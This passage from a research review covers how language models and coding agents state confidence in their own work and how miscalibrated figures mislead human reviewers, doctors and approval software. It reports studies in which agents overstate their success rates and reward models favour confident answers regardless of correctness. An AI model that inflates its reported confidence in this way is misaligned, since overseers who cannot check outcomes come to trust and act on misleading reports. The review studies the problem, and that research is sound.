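In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different drift on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. They asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a confidence estimate after every step. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the estimates distinguished successes from failures best early in the work and less well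 later. The model doing the work gave the estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues used a second copy as an observer. That may explain why confidence moved in opposite directions in the two studies, though the tasks and most of the models also differed.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. After each contract the model accepted, they told it whether it had succeeded. At the end, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but it became no better at predicting which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly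 broke even.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Kaddour and colleagues tested a bug-hunting instruction that told the reviewing model to find edge cases, failure modes and gaps before giving an estimate. It reduced overconfidence in all three models they tested. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The longer reviews cost about 52 cents each instead of 23.

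One change to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, failed even though the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working because it looked like a sensible one-line addition. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later part of the program would leave the new field out of its output.

Lower estimates can improve calibration without being better informed. When most changes fail, subtracting 12 points from every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost uniformly, by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, and its AUROC did not improve. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so the search for bugs may have added information for these models. With only 100 tasks, though, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

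Kaddour and colleagues calibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates much better with a simple statistical correction than with the bug hunt. The correction, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual success, and it reduced ECE to 0.01. If they fitted the curve to the same 100 tasks, that result somewhat overstates how well the correction works. The correction also keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58, and most corrected estimates would have to be fairly close to 35%. They would no longer mislead a reviewer about the overall risk, but they would give little help in choosing which change to review first.

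A second opinion from another company's model didn't offer much protection either. When the three models made ordinary estimates before the work, they all agreed on pass or fail for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they were instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Harder tasks, more overconfidence

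Part of the gap exists because SWE-bench Pro is difficult. The same stated confidence can be too low for easy work and too high for hard work, as with the documentation edits and database changes in the previous section.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in eleven models from 2025 or earlier. Across several sets of questions, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

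The researchers wrote a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true probability. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

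The simplest explanation is statistical. If stated confidence is only a noisy indication of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as tasks get harder. The model will then be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, even if nothing in its training favours overstating confidence. So a coding agent that looks well calibrated on routine work could become badly overconfident when a company starts giving it harder changes.

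Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%, and the correlation between the two across questions was 0.94. For the six ordinary chat models, the correlation was 0.48 and average confidence was about 14 points too high. In Barkan and colleagues' programming tasks, reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others, and sometimes worse. One likely reason is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording. A model can infer that guessing an age to within one year is unlikely to succeed, but a bug description seldom reveals how hard the repair will be.

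### Newer models, and a "hallucination rate" that measures something else

Newer models' stated confidence has tracked outcomes well on easier questions. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia questions, and the models answered 91% and 92% correctly. Their stated confidence had an ECE of 0.029 and 0.048, respectively, and an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94. These scores are excellent, but they depend on nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. A model this accurate can also get a low ECE just by stating confidence near its overall accuracy on every question. The result doesn't show how these models would rate their work on difficult software changes.

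The trivia test also shows how marking mistakes can make a model look overconfident. DeepSeek's measured accuracy was 86% before Meyer and colleagues examined the errors by hand. The automatic marking had rejected some correct answers, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Claude Sonnet 5, and dropping one disputed question added almost another point. Both models' confidence then looked more justified. But the researchers examined only answers marked wrong, so they could not catch wrong answers marked right.

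In a smaller test, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave a confidence figure for each. Among the claims that the researchers could settle from Wikipedia, average confidence was 92% for true claims and 83% for false ones, of which there were only five. A reader who saw 83% beside a false date of birth would have had little reason to check it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for language models, which is easy to mistake for a measure of overconfidence. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which describes the test, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, including those it partly answered or declined to answer.

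Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 16. Its hallucination rate is 24 out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 60%. The rate doesn't include stated confidence, so it would be the same if the model had marked all 24 wrong answers "10% confident". It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and a model that often guesses can still state calibrated confidence in its guesses.

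### Ranking answers better than chance

Poorly calibrated confidence often still helps separate successes from failures. On 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likely success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, although successive Claude models improved. Kim and Kang found that the stated confidence of five small open models had an average AUROC of 0.70 and an average ECE of 0.43.

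AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. It is easier to rank a trivial edit above a redesign of the billing system than to rank two difficult edits, so a test of only hard tasks will tend to give low scores. This may be one reason the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments did so badly.

Some of this discrimination may come from recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers. Kim and Kang gave models either the correct answer to a question or another model's plausible wrong answer, and asked for their confidence in each. Confidence in the correct answer was only 5.6 points higher on average. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. This matters for code review because an agent may rate database changes as risky in general and still be unable to identify which one is faulty.

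Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. If a company automatically approved answers at that level, the rewording alone would change those decisions. DeepSeek was nearly calibrated under one request but clearly underconfident when a separate request asked whether a given answer was correct, with an average confidence of only 78%. Spelling also had an effect in Kim and Kang's tests, where replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points. Any measured calibration error is therefore specific to the combination of model, task and prompt.

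### Search results and code execution

Tools can raise or lower unjustified confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered without tools, another used a tool because its prompt told it to, and the third had extra training in using the tool. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, the researchers looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong. Average confidence on those wrong answers was:

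| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The first two sets contain factual questions, and the others contain mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues argue that a search can return irrelevant or wrong text that still makes an answer seem supported. Running code gives definite feedback, such as an error message or an unexpected result, which can expose a mistake.

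The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The model used search only on factual questions and ran code only on mathematics questions, so the tool and the type of question changed together. The measure also leaves out correct answers. If confidence in those fell by the same amount, running code would have made the model more cautious but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Even in the best result, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 87%.

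The finding suggests that a coding agent's stated confidence may deserve more trust when it comes after running tests than when it is based on reading documentation. But the tests have to cover the fault. A billing change can pass every existing test and still charge customers twice if no test covers repeat payments.

### Training that favours confident answers

Developers train a base model, which has learned to continue text, to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. This training, often called instruction tuning, makes the model more useful but can worsen its calibration.

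*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. When confidence was taken from the probability each model gave to each answer, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the tuned ones, while accuracy improved by only 3.7 points. Putting the question into the chat format that products normally use raised ECE further, to 0.22, a much smaller increase than the one from instruction tuning.

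Reward models may be one cause. Developers often train a separate model to predict which responses people will prefer, then adjust the main model to score well on those predictions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often gave higher scores to confident responses whether or not they were correct. Training on such scores would teach the main model to express more confidence without making it more accurate. The comparison of base and tuned models fits this explanation, but it can't separate the effect of reward models from that of training on example responses, which is also part of instruction tuning.

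Instruction tuning can't be the whole cause of poor stated confidence. When asked for a percentage, the base models already had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the tuned models with the chat format. Part of the problem was that the models rated each of the four possible answers separately, so their figures didn't have to add up to 100%. When the chat format presented the answers as the model's own, the four figures added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the form of the question.

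### The model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model gives an answer higher confidence just because it is presented as the model's own. They placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from less than 2 points in the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 in the larger Qwen3 model, and was 11 in GPT-5.2.

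This result goes against chatbots' familiar tendency to agree with their users. If that tendency had been the stronger influence, the models would have been more confident in the user's answers. The researchers call the effect "ownership bias" and recommend presenting an answer as the user's whenever a model rates it. This requires no retraining, and a company with a coding agent would follow it by pasting the finished change into a new conversation and asking about it there.

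In the multiple-choice test, many of the models' "own" answers were ones they had not chosen, because the researchers made them rate all four options. That test therefore measured the effect of the label. But the effect also appeared when the models answered the same kind of questions freely, averaging 16.5 points.

A model may also favour its own answers because they match what it has learned. Kim and Kang never told their models who had written an answer, yet a model that got a question wrong rated its own answer 4.4 points higher than a different model's wrong answer, and about level with the correct one. A match with what the model has learned could explain that difference, but not the effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, because they compared identical answers.

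Favouritism alone doesn't explain overconfidence in code either. When Kaddour and colleagues swapped the changes between models on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was on average 74% confident in its own changes and 51% in Gemini's, but Gemini was 72% confident in its own and 91% in GPT-5.2-Codex's. Both models were overconfident about both sets of changes. In the main experiment, too, a copy of the model made the estimates, reviewing the change as someone else's. An agent that states its confidence in its own work, in the same conversation, might be even more overconfident.

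### Confidence as willingness to keep an answer

Stated confidence may also depart from outcomes because it partly reflects something other than the chance of being correct. In an experiment by Kumaran, models stated their confidence in an answer before learning that they could keep or withdraw it. Their confidence was a better predictor of that choice than of correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models.

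If a model withdrew every answer below some level of confidence, its stated confidence would predict withdrawal perfectly and correctness less well, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. To test whether this explains the gap, Kumaran took four models that answer without lengthy reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that overlapped with their token probabilities, which predicted correctness better in those models. The remainder still predicted whether the models kept or withdrew an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

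Stated confidence seems to include an inclination to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated token probabilities did, but improved predictions of when a model would decline to answer.

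Measurements inside Google's Gemma 4 support the same account. Kumaran trained simple predictors on the model's internal activity just after it answered, before it was offered the choice to keep or withdraw its answer. The predictors achieved an AUROC of about 0.94 for the later choice, but only 0.66 for whether the answer was correct.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Stated confidence again predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But the probability of the final answer predicts correctness poorly once a model has written out its reasoning, so removing the overlap is less informative. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did.

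Stated confidence doesn't predict every kind of action. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven older models for the probability of future events, then had them bet at market odds. No model bet on the side implied by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and some bet against it more often than not. In another test, the models had a search tool that reliably gave the right answer and were told to use it only when unsure. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for one model it was close to zero. Barkan and colleagues found closer agreement in their contract experiment, where the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. A company therefore can't assume that a coding agent that states 60% confidence in a change will run another test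 before submitting it.

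## How an unreliable figure misleads people who cannot see the outcomes

Someone who approves a coding agent's changes and never hears which ones failed has little reason to doubt the agent's confidence figures. The obvious way to use them is to review the low-confidence changes and skip the high-confidence ones. How much harm this does depends on how much effort a check takes and how serious a missed fault would be.

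### The review threshold

Suppose a check costs k and always catches a fault, while a fault that slips through costs L. If p is the chance that a change is correct, skipping the check costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking costs k either way. Skipping is therefore cheaper only when

p > 1 − k/L

If reading a change takes half an hour and repairing a missed fault takes five hours, as before, then k is 1 and L is 10 in half-hours, and the threshold is 90%.

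As before, a reviewer who believes the overconfident agent's figures skips the 100 changes marked 95%. The costs of that and other policies are:

| Policy | Changes read | Faults missed | Cost of reading | Cost of missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the figures, as the reviewer expects | 100 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Trust the figures, as it turns out | 100 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
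| Read everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Read nothing | 0 | 76 | 0 | 760 | 760 |

The reviewer expects the policy to save the company 25 hours of work, but it adds 100. The policy still looks like a success to the reviewer, because reading takes 50 hours instead of 100 and the 150 hours of repairs come later, perhaps for another team.

Overconfidence does this damage only when the threshold lies between the true accuracy and the stated confidence. For the changes marked 95%, of which 70% are correct, this happens when a missed fault costs between about 3 and 20 times as much as a check. Below that range, skipping the check is the right decision anyway, and above it, even a reviewer who believes the 95% will read the change. The same inflated figure could therefore harm a team that maintains an online shop but not one that handles bank transfers.

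Real reviewers also overlook faults. If a reviewer catches only a share d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − k/(dL), which is 80% for a reviewer who catches half. Reading the changes marked 95% would still be worthwhile, since 100 units of reading would prevent about 15 faults, worth 150 units.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 software practitioners, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. These answers concern AI-generated code in general, so they don't show how much a confidence figure adds to the temptation to skip reading.

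### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what people do with inaccurate confidence figures they can't check. Their 126 participants looked at photos and guessed whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage beside it and gave a final answer.

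The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, and only its confidence differed. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for a second and 80% for a third, with individual figures up to 15 points above or below the group's average. Each person had ten practice photos, a questionnaire and then 30 test photos. Nobody learned which answers were right, so participants could judge the AI only by comparing its suggestions with their own guesses. People working without help got about 65% of these photos right.

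Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised the opposite fault. Most thought that the figures were about right. The three groups gave the AI similar trust ratings, but they used its advice differently. Li and colleagues measured misuse, the share of wrong suggestions that people switched to, and disuse, the share of correct suggestions that they did not switch to. The table includes a second experiment, in which participants had help during practice:

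| Average stated confidence | Help during practice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | None | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | None | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Feedback and disclosure | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Feedback and disclosure | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Feedback and disclosure | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

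Nine of the 30 test suggestions were wrong, so the rise in misuse from 28% to 41% means that each person adopted, on average, just over one more wrong suggestion. That still removed about two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. The disuse rates were high even with accurate figures, but they include photos where the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to switch, so the difference between groups is more informative than the rates themselves.

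Underconfidence did as much harm as overconfidence here because every wrong answer carried the same penalty, whatever caused it. The harms are less equal in code review, where a needless check loses 1 unit and a missed fault loses 10 under the values used above. A company that had to choose would therefore usually prefer confidence figures that are too low.

Li and colleagues also chose a mild error. The coding agents in the previous section overstated their success rates by far more than 10 points. A larger gap might mislead people more, or they might notice it more easily, even without feedback.

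An inflated figure can also make people more confident in their own judgments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which participants' confidence in themselves followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it, and immediate feedback only partly reduced the effect. Reviewers often take a second look because they doubt their own judgment, so this effect would weaken that safeguard.

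### Telling people that the figures are wrong

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people three kinds of help during the practice round. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, showed whether each practice answer was right and, at the end of the round, reported how accurate the AI had been. Participants again got no feedback on the 30 test photos.

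This time 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. The announcement probably explains most of this, because ten practice photos are too few to show much about calibration. An AI whose stated 80% confidence was accurate would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. More surprisingly, a quarter of the group chose another description of the AI after reading the announcement and ticking a box to confirm that they understood it.

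Recognising the problem didn't solve it. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy rose from 7.2 to 8.0 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62), and remained well below the 12.5 points people gained from the calibrated AI.

Participants came to doubt the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures. Their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before. They could in principle have subtracted 10 points from each figure and kept using the advice. Li and colleagues suggest that people may judge an overconfident machine as they would an arrogant colleague.

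The wording of the announcement may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took the example literally would have discounted the figures too much. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording, because everyone in it got all three kinds of help together. The comparison with unaided participants is also between two separate experiments, not between groups randomly assigned within one.

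A company that warns reviewers that "these scores tend to be too high" may replace one kind of mistake with another, because reviewers can't learn from the warning how much too high the scores are or which of the agent's answers remain reliable.

### Confident advice on logic puzzles

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference. In the study, 184 people worked on 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles and wrong for ten. In an earlier pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles.

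Fregosi and colleagues apply the terms "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" to advice on one puzzle at a time. Advice is calibrated if it is right and marked high confidence, or wrong and marked low. Wrong advice marked high and right advice marked low are both miscalibrated. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with calibrated advice, but by only 2 points with miscalibrated advice.

Even a system that is calibrated in the usual sense gets some high-confidence answers wrong, and under this definition all of those answers would be miscalibrated. A system that gave only the study's calibrated advice would have an AUROC of 1, meaning its confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that gave only the miscalibrated advice would have an AUROC of 0, like an extreme version of the inverted agent described earlier.

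The 18-point difference therefore compares a perfect ranking with a reversed one. It mixes calibration with discrimination, so a company can't use it to estimate how much it would gain by correcting figures that are too high but in the right order.

The experiment does show how strongly people respond to a confidence label. It measures automation bias as the number of times people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the number of times they kept it. This ratio was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labelled high confidence and 0.14 when it was labelled low. A similar ratio covers people whose first answer was wrong and who then received right advice. They kept their wrong answer about six times as often as they changed it when the label was low (5.96), but only about half as often when the label was high (0.53).

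Participants also rated advice as more useful when its confidence label was high, at 2.48 on a four-point scale, than when it was low, at 1.87. Whether the label suited the advice made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A product team that asked users whether they liked its confidence labels could easily get approval for misleading ones.

The calibrated group had only eight puzzles and the miscalibrated group had seven, and everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. Some of the 18 points may therefore reflect which puzzles were in each group. Fregosi and colleagues also kept wrong or badly labelled advice out of the first three puzzles to avoid early distrust.

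Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, people given wrong advice were right 40% of the time when it came with high confidence and 45% when it came with low confidence. However, the test of whether confidence mattered more for wrong advice than for right advice narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the influence of confidence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. A reviewer who reads an agent's reasoning may therefore pay less attention to its stated confidence.

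### Clinicians and pharmacists

Professionals might be harder to mislead than members of the public guessing cities. The evidence on professionals comes mostly from medicine, and little of it isolates the effect of a confidence figure.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians who treat breast cancer diagnose ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI displayed a probability below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less and took longer than when it displayed no probability. When it displayed 90% or more, their accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with none (p = 0.020), which the researchers attribute to overreliance.

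That is weak support for the claim. All the clinicians saw the version without probabilities first, so tiredness or harder images later on could explain such a small drop. Accuracy was also 8.7 points lower with low displayed confidence, yet the reported p-value for this much larger drop is 0.675, nowhere near significant, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

A study of pharmacists is a partial counterexample. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 30 pharmacists to one of two AI aids for checking whether a bottle held the right pills. Both aids recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle, but one also showed a chart of the model's uncertainty. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists with the chart rejected it in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%), and those without it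 in 23 of 30 (76.7%). Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference is two decisions.

Pharmacists with the chart also accepted fewer of the AI's correct approvals (94.1%, against 99.2% without it). They seem to have become more cautious in general, and across all bottles they were right slightly less often (93.1% against 94.2%). These pharmacists could see the outcomes, because the program told them after every bottle whether they had decided correctly (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*).

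Doctors vary widely in how willing they are to follow an AI at all. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists resisted 86% of the wrong advice when their own diagnosis was right, but adopted only 10% of the correct advice when their own diagnosis was wrong. An inflated confidence figure would have little opportunity to mislead doctors who so rarely change their diagnosis.

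*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment varied the suggestions but not any confidence attached to them, so it shows how far an AI with a good reputation can mislead experts, apart from any effect of a confidence figure.

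A citation, like a stated confidence level, can persuade people to accept advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Physicians whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. This is indirect evidence about confidence figures, but a cue that makes people accept more good advice can also make them accept more bad advice.

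A more direct test would give doctors an overconfident AI and withhold the outcomes. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built both a calibrated and an overconfident simulated assistant, but tested doctors only with the calibrated one because they couldn't recruit enough participants for both. They also revealed the correct diagnosis after every case. Even with a calibrated assistant and this feedback, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The evidence that overconfident figures mislead professionals therefore still comes largely from experiments with the public.

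### Software that routes work by confidence

A person may eventually become suspicious of an unreliable figure, but software that compares the figure with a fixed threshold will keep acting on it unless someone feeds outcomes back into the software.

Suppose the company programs the 90% rule into the approval system instead of asking a reviewer to apply it. From every 200 changes like those in the example, the system approves the 100 marked 95% and lets 30 faults through. After ten such batches, it has let 300 faults through with no change to the threshold.

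The reviewer may think the system works well. Of the 100 changes it sends for review, those marked 80% and 60%, 46 prove faulty, so the agent's lower confidence appears justified. The reviewer doesn't see the approved changes, where the agent's stated confidence is least accurate.

A fixed threshold can also fail when the figures change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. If an update led the agent to write 92% where it used to write 80%, the system would approve 160 changes out of 200 instead of 100. The missed faults would rise from 30 to 54 and the total cost from 400 to 580, even though the code was no worse. Raising the threshold to 96% would stop the losses, but every change would then go to the reviewer, so the figure would no longer reduce the reviewer's work.

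Medical researchers have considered similar filters. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes an advisory tool that would show a clinician only suggestions whose confidence reaches a threshold, such as 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. The filter makes sense because clinicians have to verify every suggestion they see, and a confident wrong one may bias them or take extra effort to rule out. But it helps only if suggestions that reach the threshold are much more likely to be right than those that don't.

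In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models listed possible diagnoses for 318 skin cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Diagnoses with higher ratings matched those of a dermatologist panel more often, though all three models were overconfident. But that comparison pools each model's first choice with its less likely alternatives, so it doesn't show whether confidence can separate difficult cases from easy ones. Each model's confidence in its first choice averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and tracked the difficulty of the case weakly at best. Sending only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore do little to pick out the difficult ones, and the researchers advise clinics not to rely on such filtering with these models.

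## How reviewers who see the outcomes come to discount or ignore the figure

A reviewer who hears which changes failed can react to an overconfident agent in at least four ways. One is to correct its figures mentally, for example by reading "95%" as 70%. Another is to ignore the figures and judge each change on other grounds. Some reviewers may turn against the agent and reject its changes, including the good ones, and others may stop checking and accept everything unread. tianpan.co's account of users who stop reading the number doesn't distinguish these reactions, but their costs differ greatly. For the 200 changes in the example, with a check costing 1 and a missed fault costing 10, they compare as follows:

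| Reviewer's reaction | Changes read | Faults missed | Correct changes lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the figures | 100 | 30 | 0 | 400 |
| Corrects the figures | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Ignores the figures but knows the base rate | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Rejects every change | 0 | 0 | 124 | The value of 124 correct changes |
| Accepts everything unread | 0 | 76 | 0 | 760 |

Reviewers who correct the figures and reviewers who ignore them behave the same way here, so a manager couldn't tell them apart by watching what they read. Reviewers who reject or accept everything are reacting more to the agent or the workload than to the figure, but a bad figure can push people in that direction. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment with city photos, people who learned that the AI was overconfident adopted fewer of its correct suggestions.

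### When ignoring the figure costs nothing

A reviewer who has learned that the three groups of changes are right 70, 60 and 45% of the time knows that none comes close to the 90% threshold for skipping a check. The confidence figure can't change the decision, so a sensible reviewer would stop looking at it.

The figure can still matter for other decisions. It would help most if missing a fault were about 2.6 times as bad as doing a check, which puts the threshold at the agent's base rate of 62%. A reviewer who ignored the figure would lose about 200 units, whether by reading everything or reading nothing. One who read only the changes marked 80% or 60% would lose 178 units, 100 from reading and 78 from the faults missed in the top group. Even in this best case, the figure reduces the loss by only about a tenth.

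Ignoring the figure is a mistake when a reviewer has time to read only 40 changes before a deadline, because those marked 60% are still the best ones to read. The same reviewer might be right to ignore it on a quiet day.

All this assumes the reviewer knows how often each group is right. Most reviewers don't, and have to learn it from the outcomes they happen to see.

### Correcting a figure from experience

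People can learn to correct a misleading confidence figure if it is still informative and they see each outcome immediately. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The simulated AI was right half the time.

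Each person made 50 such judgments with one of four versions of the AI. One version gave ordinary confidence figures, one gave figures that were too high and one gave figures that were too low. The last version was inverted, with higher confidence for wrong answers. The share of correct judgments rose in all four groups:

| AI's confidence | First ten judgments | Last ten judgments |
|---|---|---|
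| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Inverted | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten judgments they accepted 19% of them, while still recognising 92% of the right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. Let c be the stated confidence and v the chance of being right that a person assigns to the answer after seeing c. The model relates the two in log-odds:

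log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the person's belief at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly their belief responds to the figure. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the figure at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, so their belief is the same whatever the figure is. If w is negative, their belief falls as the figure rises.

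After each outcome, the person's prediction error is 1 − v if the answer was right and 0 − v if it was wrong, where v is their belief that the answer would be right. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times this error. Sensitivity changes by its own learning rate times the error times the log-odds of the stated confidence, so an error changes sensitivity more when the stated confidence is extreme. The learning rates differ between right and wrong answers.

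On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Stated confidence of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the perceived log-odds were 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. Suppose the answer turns out wrong, which makes the prediction error −0.89. In the group with the overconfident AI, the learning rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w:

- b falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19.
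- w falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.

The next answer marked 90% then has perceived log-odds of 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, or a probability of about 82%. Two more errors in a row on answers marked 90% would lower this to 71% and then 60%.

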